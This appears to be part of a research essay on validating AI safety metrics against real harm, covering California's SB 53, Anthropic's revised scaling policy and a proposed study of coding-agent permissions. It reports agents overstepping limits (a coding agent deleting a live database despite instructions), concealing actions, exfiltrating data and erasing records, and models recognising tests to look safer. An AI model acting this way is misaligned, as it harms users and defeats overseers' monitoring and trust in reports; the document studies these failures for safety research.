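Policy adoption is easy to observe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report safety test results before releasing a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New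 York and Illinois also have frontier-AI laws, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

Outsiders can only partly observe compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has published its framework, but the summaries of catastrophic risks that large developers must send the state every three months are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The published documents may also lack the detail needed to check compliance, since Kaur found that developers rarely give the exact numbers behind their test results.

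SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, had included audits. In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor, and auditor registration was not due to begin until 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order then moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. For now, California relies largely on what companies report about themselves, as Ontario relied on its hospitals' own reports.

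A company that makes materially false statements about its compliance faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties. The same fine applies to failing to report an incident. It is sensible to fine the failure to report rather than the incident itself, because fining companies for having incidents would give them a reason not to look for them, much as hospitals had a reason not to readmit patients.

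Outsiders can also compare the promises in a company's framework with its later safety reports. This reveals missing reports and skipped tests, but not a badly run test that the company made sound rigorous.

Changes in practice are even harder to observe. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its test results, the kind of decision a safety framework should produce. But outsiders can't tell how much the company's framework, the new laws or the bad publicity after the July break-in influenced the decision.

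Incident reports will provide limited evidence about outcomes. According to National Law Review, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may not qualify on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and that provision might apply to similar cases. Companies did not have to report these incidents before 2026, so even a complete count would have no earlier figure for comparison. If reports increase, researchers won't know whether there were more incidents or companies reported a larger share of them.

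Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge whether the law works. Waiting longer won't fully settle that question without a count from before the law for comparison.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

A company can also withdraw a policy that others have counted as a milestone. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

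Nobody had measured how much risk the pledge prevented, so the revision does not show that Anthropic's models became more dangerous. If the company would have abandoned the pledge under pressure, losing it may have changed little, and a weaker promise that the company keeps could be worth more. But if the company would have kept the pledge, the revision removed a safeguard. Nobody could have known which was true from the pledge's adoption in 2023.

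California's law was already in force when Anthropic made the change. The law requires a large developer to publish its framework, update it every year and report major changes within 30 days, but a developer can do all of this while weakening the protections in its framework.

Companies can drop safety commitments, just as patients in medical studies can stop taking their pills. A study of company frameworks would therefore have to record when each commitment ended as well as when it began. Otherwise, it would count the years after Anthropic's pledge ended as years when it was in force.

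### Comparing places and dates

The usual way to estimate a policy's effect from a natural experiment is to compare the change in a place that adopted it with the change in a place that didn't:

effect = (after − before, with the policy) − (after − before, without the policy)

This works only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the policy, officials counted the outcome the same way throughout, and the policy affected only the place that adopted it. The last condition is especially doubtful because AI developers usually sell the same model everywhere. Here is an invented example with two states that count frauds committed with AI.

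| Frauds per million people per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Other state, if developers change the model only where the law applies | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Other state, if developers change the model everywhere | 50 | 30 | −20 |

A comparison between California and Texas could make a successful law look useless. If developers change the model only where the law requires it, the estimated effect is 15 fewer frauds per million people. If they change it everywhere, the estimate is zero, even though the law has protected both states.

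The small number of adopters is also a problem. Suppose one of four similar jurisdictions passes a law. Even if the law does nothing, that jurisdiction has a one in four chance of showing the best trend. With 50 jurisdictions the chance would be one in 50, but fewer than 50 have adopted frontier-AI laws at separate dates. Governments also don't choose their dates at random. A state may pass a law because of a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

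For catastrophic harm, even many adopters and perfect records would not be enough to validate policy adoption as a surrogate. Suppose a policy halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without one rises only from about 90% to 95%, so a clean decade would be weak evidence that the policy works. If we initially thought the policy was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, we would need about 138 years without a catastrophe to consider halving twice as likely as no effect.

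California's definition of catastrophe is broader than human extinction or loss of control over AI. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the definition includes foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring 50 or more people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Events of that size may eventually happen often enough for researchers to count them, but they would be poor evidence about much larger ones.

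Most of these obstacles are much smaller for compliance and practice, because companies do things every month that researchers could count. They could record how many weeks each developer tested a model before release, how many planned tests it completed, and how quickly it fixed the faults it found. Each release would provide another observation, and it wouldn't matter that the same model is sold everywhere, because researchers would be measuring what the developer did.

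SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework only if their revenue exceeds $500 million, so companies just below that threshold could serve as a comparison group for those just above it. If both groups tested their models in similar ways before 2026 and only the larger companies' testing improved afterwards, that would be evidence that the law changed practice. However, there may be only a few companies near the threshold, and those that already had frameworks may have changed nothing when the law took effect.

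The best evidence would come from people who watch the work being done, like the observers in Colorado's operating rooms. California's executive order of September 2026 raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers on site at frontier AI companies. If the verifiers recorded the same details before and after a new rule took effect, they could show whether developers followed it and what they changed. Researchers would still need the kind of outcome data a full validation study collects to connect those changes to harm.

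## What a validation study for an AI safety proxy would need

None of the AI research described so far measured how a set of changes affected both a safety score and harm to people. Such a study is feasible for some harms. Coding agents are a good place to start, because companies log millions of agent sessions and some of the agents' mistakes destroy files or leak data. In the example below, researchers want to know whether a permissions test, which measures how often an agent exceeds its instructions in set tasks, can serve as a surrogate for the damage agents do in use.

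### Designing the study

The researchers first need a true endpoint that they can count, such as an unauthorised action by a deployed agent that causes somebody to lose data, money or working time. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates real harm from demonstrations. It counts as real harm a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer. The study should count events like the deletion and exclude demonstrations.

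The researchers also need a severity scale. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an agent took during a task, from level 0 (it did only what the user asked) to level 6. At level 6, for example, an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of having sent it. The grade depends partly on whether the agent exceeded its privileges and whether anyone could undo the action. In one set of tests, a defence stopped every attack by the usual pass-or-fail count, but the agent still took an action outside its scope. The validation study should report each grade separately, because minor events would dominate any total.

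The permissions test has to cover the situations in which agents do damage. An attacker triggers the failure in all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a public test. But in 92 of the registry's 487 records, the agent failed without any attacker.

Next, the researchers define the intervention class in writing before they see any results. It might be "additional training intended to keep a coding agent within its permissions", which excludes filters and approval prompts. They should record every change in the class, including those the company abandoned, because Schultzberg warns that his correction for noise is biased if the records include only changes that passed an earlier screen. Since the company won't give customers versions it expects to be dangerous, the result will apply only to changes that would pass the same safety check.

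For each change, the researchers run the permissions test on the old and new versions, and the company randomly assigns customers to one or the other. It should assign whole organisations instead of single sessions, because if agents from both groups communicated, the new version could affect the old one's behaviour and make the comparison less reliable. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents, and in seven of them several agents communicated through an improvised channel, such as a public wiki.

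Suppose 1 session in 10,000 leads to a harmful action, and a change reduces that rate by 30%. With a million sessions in each group, the researchers would expect about 100 harmful actions with the old version and 70 with the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from 0.52 to 0.95, which is just enough to show a benefit. Testing thirty such changes would take 60 million sessions and produce about 5,000 harmful actions. If only 1 session in a million led to harm, the same study would take 6 billion sessions.

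The researchers should publish exact counts and say what they counted. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur describes a report in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response from Anthropic's Claude 2 that was worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell what share of responses were harmful, which would better reflect what users receive.

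People who don't know the scores should judge the outcomes. They would read the agent's log, instructions and permissions without knowing which version produced the log. Judging an outcome often requires interpretation. In six of the 22 incidents, the agent couldn't have completed its task within the rules, and in nine the public reports don't show whether it could. Scientific American describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some prompts were faulty, but some agents also went beyond their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended. A judge who knew that a version had scored well might be quicker to blame the prompt.

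Two people should grade each event independently. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the registry doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. Automated graders have other weaknesses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* found that a panel of AI judges largely agreed on severity rankings but shared a blind spot for chains of escalating actions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* used Claude Opus 4.7 to score severity within broad tiers, although 7 of its 44 incidents came from that model.

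The judges can't grade an event that nobody noticed, so people should also read a sample of sessions that raised no alarm. Most of these will be harmless, so the researchers can oversample sessions in which the agent deleted or sent something, then correct for this when they estimate the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest similar sampling for rare failures.

The threshold effect depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Under Kaur's rule, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than the harm of an unnecessary delay divided by the harm of an unsafe release. If an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful, the acceptable risk is about 1%. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, reducing the permitted error from 10% to 1% would raise the threshold from 2.94 points to about 5.4. The company could then release only about 1.5% of changes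 without an A/B test, down from 13.7%. A validated safety score would therefore let a company skip far fewer A/B tests than a commercial score of the same quality.

Finally, the researchers should test the relationship on changes they didn't use to estimate it. Williams and colleagues froze their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before they examined the held-out data from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. A validation study could estimate the relationship from 30 changes, then publish predictions for the next ten before counting the harm. Once the company starts to rely on the score, it should keep running random audits.

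### The cost of small numbers

Even a strong correlation means little if it comes from a few interventions. Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r observed across n interventions. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.8 across 12 interventions, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.33, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.45 to 1.75. Converting these limits back gives correlations of 0.42 and 0.94, and squaring them gives R-squared values of 0.17 and 0.89.

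| Interventions, all with an observed correlation of 0.8 | 95% interval for R-squared |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.17 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.38 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

The German agency's cut-offs for medical surrogates are an R-squared of 0.49 or less for a low correlation and 0.72 or more for a high one. A study of 12 interventions is too small to tell the two apart. A study of 100 would be just large enough to rule out a low correlation, but not to establish whether the correlation was high.

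These intervals ignore measurement noise, so the real uncertainty is greater. Schultzberg simulated companies that estimated their release rule from past changes and aimed for no more than 5% of shipped changes to fail to help. With 100 past changes, 20% of the simulated companies exceeded that limit, and with 400, 6% did. In the worst case, 16.8% of shipped changes failed to help.

### What data exist, and who holds them

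Public catalogues list many incidents but can't show how often agents cause harm. Of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, 184 (38%) involve real harm, but this share mainly reflects how people learned of the events. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and failures in use, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. Among the generative systems that acted on their own, the share of records involving real harm was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. This difference doesn't prove autonomy is dangerous, because nobody knows how many agents of either type ran without incident.

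Other collections have the same limitation. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that documented nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving users. METR took 21 of its 44 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may reflect what the companies publish more than how their models behave. Most well-documented loss-of-control incidents also happened before release. Only one of the 22 in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* occurred in deployment.

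The developers hold most of the data a validation study needs, including session counts, model versions and test scores. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and found about 1,000 that triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests. Outsiders have no equivalent data. Williams and colleagues found that public conversations can support rough predictions about chatbots, but they say that agents would need separate validation. Customers hold some of the remaining data. For example, a developer's log may show that an agent deleted a folder, but not whether the customer had a backup.

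California is also collecting incident reports, and the first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). But the law exempts the companies' incident reports from public records requests and limits the annual report to anonymised, aggregated information (Counsel Stack). Readers therefore won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025), so they can't connect the incidents to evaluation scores.

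### Can researchers test AI like drugs?

Philosophers have debated whether medicine's methods suit AI. In 2019 the ethicist Alex London argued that doctors often don't know how a drug works and rely on trials instead. Medical machine-learning systems are similarly opaque and learn statistical associations without a theory behind them, which suggests that trials could establish their reliability too.

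Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, accept that AI systems resemble drugs in being opaque, but object to inferring that trials will therefore work for AI. They argue that medicine learned from experience that drug trials work, and that the opacity of drugs doesn't explain why. They therefore use the analogy to suggest research strategies, which may not work or may need to be adapted. They write about medical software, and some trials in that field closely follow the drug model. One randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read by two people or by one person with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and less work for staff, and the investigators planned to keep following the women to study clinical outcomes.

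The analogy holds best for what a trial should record. Ratti and Zuchowski stress that drug testing produces not only a drug but also information, such as the right dose, the patients who benefit and the conditions in which the treatment stops working. They want a similar record for machine-learning systems. For the permissions test, the record would list the tools, software, users and access rights that the validation covered, so that a developer could check whether a new use falls within those limits.

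The analogy is weaker once a product is in use, because developers keep changing their models, whereas the molecule in a pill stays the same after approval. Even if a model doesn't change, the conditions around it can. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a system that learned to recognise COVID-19 from common symptoms and could fail when new variants caused different symptoms.

### Objections and replies

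AI models change within months, so a validated relationship between a proxy and a harm may expire before it is useful. Medicine has faced this problem more slowly, for example when new drugs led researchers to re-examine the surrogate for colon cancer. A developer can update the relationship continuously. With 10 million sessions a month, it could test five changes a month at the size calculated above and collect 30 in six months, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive. A new ability, such as access to a payment system, should start a new class, since Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold after a sudden change in what models can do. Continuous updating fails when a harm is so rare, or a developer so small, that collecting the data takes longer than the relationship lasts.

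Unlike a blood marker, a model's test score can change because the model recognises the test. A validation study can detect much of this problem because it counts harm in real use. If a change to the model mainly teaches it to recognise tests, its score improves but the harm doesn't fall, which weakens the measured association between the two. Recognising tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In the incidents that *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* reviews, Google's Gemini stopped all three of its break-ins once it recognised that the target was real. The study would miss a model that also behaves well in ordinary use and waits for a rare opportunity to cause harm, because such a model would do no harm during the study.

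Developers will optimise for any score that affects release or funding. The study should therefore include changes that developers made to raise the score, because they will later use the score to justify releasing such changes. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies keep test items private. Drug companies too choose compounds that improve the surrogate, but an AI developer can try hundreds of versions in the time it takes to make one new drug. The AI developer should therefore retest the highest-scoring version on new items and audit more often than a drug company would need to.

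Training, filters, approval prompts and account bans may differ too much to form one class, but researchers can validate the score for one narrow class and then check whether the same line predicts the effects of another. There may be enough training methods to do this, since the automated researchers described earlier produced over 1,600. Even within a class, Schultzberg notes that the relationship may not be a straight line, for example if further gains on the score stop mattering once quality is high. Researchers can't validate the score this way for one-off measures such as a new law, because they can't collect 30 similar ones.

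### From mild harm to catastrophe

A relationship found for mild harms may not hold for catastrophes, which may have different causes. For example, a change could make agents more careful but also better at hiding what they do.

| Harmful actions per year | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes | 990 | 495 |
| Actions the agent deliberately conceals | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **515** |

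Suppose a change to an AI system cuts its harmful actions by almost half but doubles the number it conceals. If only a concealed action could grow into a catastrophe, the change has doubled the risk of one. A study of 100 such changes might find that the permissions test predicts total harm almost perfectly, yet developers who relied on the test would make a catastrophe more likely.

Researchers can partly check for this by testing whether the relationship holds at each grade of severity. If a better score goes with fewer lost files, data leaks and break-ins, a link to fewer disasters is more plausible. But the available data don't cover the most severe harms. No agent in METR's 44 incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse cases.

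Trial-level data cannot support this last step, because fitting a line across trials requires observed outcomes, and there are no catastrophes to count. Model organisms and risk models can make the step more or less plausible, much as animal studies do under the Animal Rule, but it remains a causal assumption.

### Provisional reliance

Few funders can wait for 30 randomised comparisons. A weaker option is to rely on an unvalidated milestone provisionally, on terms like those of accelerated approval. Before the work starts, the funder would write down:

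- a label that names the surrogate and states how strong the evidence for it is;
- a date on which the milestone expires;
- a follow-up measurement of the true endpoint, with the money and access to data already arranged;
- a rule for dropping the milestone.

Two features would avoid known weaknesses of accelerated approval. The milestone would expire on a set date unless the funder renewed it, whereas the FDA has to act to withdraw a drug. The follow-up would have to measure harm instead of relying on a second test.

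Suppose a foundation offers a research group $600,000 to develop a training method that keeps coding agents within their permissions. After six months, the retrained agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of hidden test tasks, compared with 6% for the original. The foundation records this as a provisional milestone, labelled "better score on a permissions test, link to harm unproven, expires in 18 months". It pays the next instalment on this basis but doesn't claim to have reduced harm.

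A company that the foundation recruited before making the grant then tests the method in deployment. It randomly assigns customers to the original or the retrained agent until each group has run a million sessions. If there are about 170 harmful actions in total and alarms flag ten sessions for each one, the judges have 1,700 sessions to review. Having two judges each spend 15 minutes on every flagged session, at $100 an hour, would cost $85,000, or about 14% of the grant.

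The foundation fixed its rule in advance. If the original agent causes 100 harmful actions, the rule works as follows.

| Harmful actions by the retrained agent | Decision |
|---|---|
| 74 or fewer | Keep the milestone, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is entirely below 1 |
| 75 to 99 | Extend once, with another million sessions in each group |
| 100 or more, or no result by the expiry date | Drop the milestone |

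After an extension, the foundation drops the milestone unless the combined results show a clear reduction. A useless method would pass the first round about one time in 40, while a method that halved the harm would almost always pass. The rule allows an extension because a method that reduced harm by 30% would pass the first round only about six times in ten.

Dropping the milestone means the foundation no longer counts gains on this test as progress when it considers similar training methods. It can still fund the group, which may have learned why the test was misleading. If no company will run the trial, or if the true endpoint is a catastrophe, the foundation can still make the grant on its own judgement. But it shouldn't call the milestone provisional, because no follow-up could confirm or refute it.

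A pass would show that this method reduced harm. But one method is not enough to validate the permissions test, and even 12 would leave R-squared very uncertain. Funders who want a validated test would do better to agree on one test and one definition of harm, and to pool their results.
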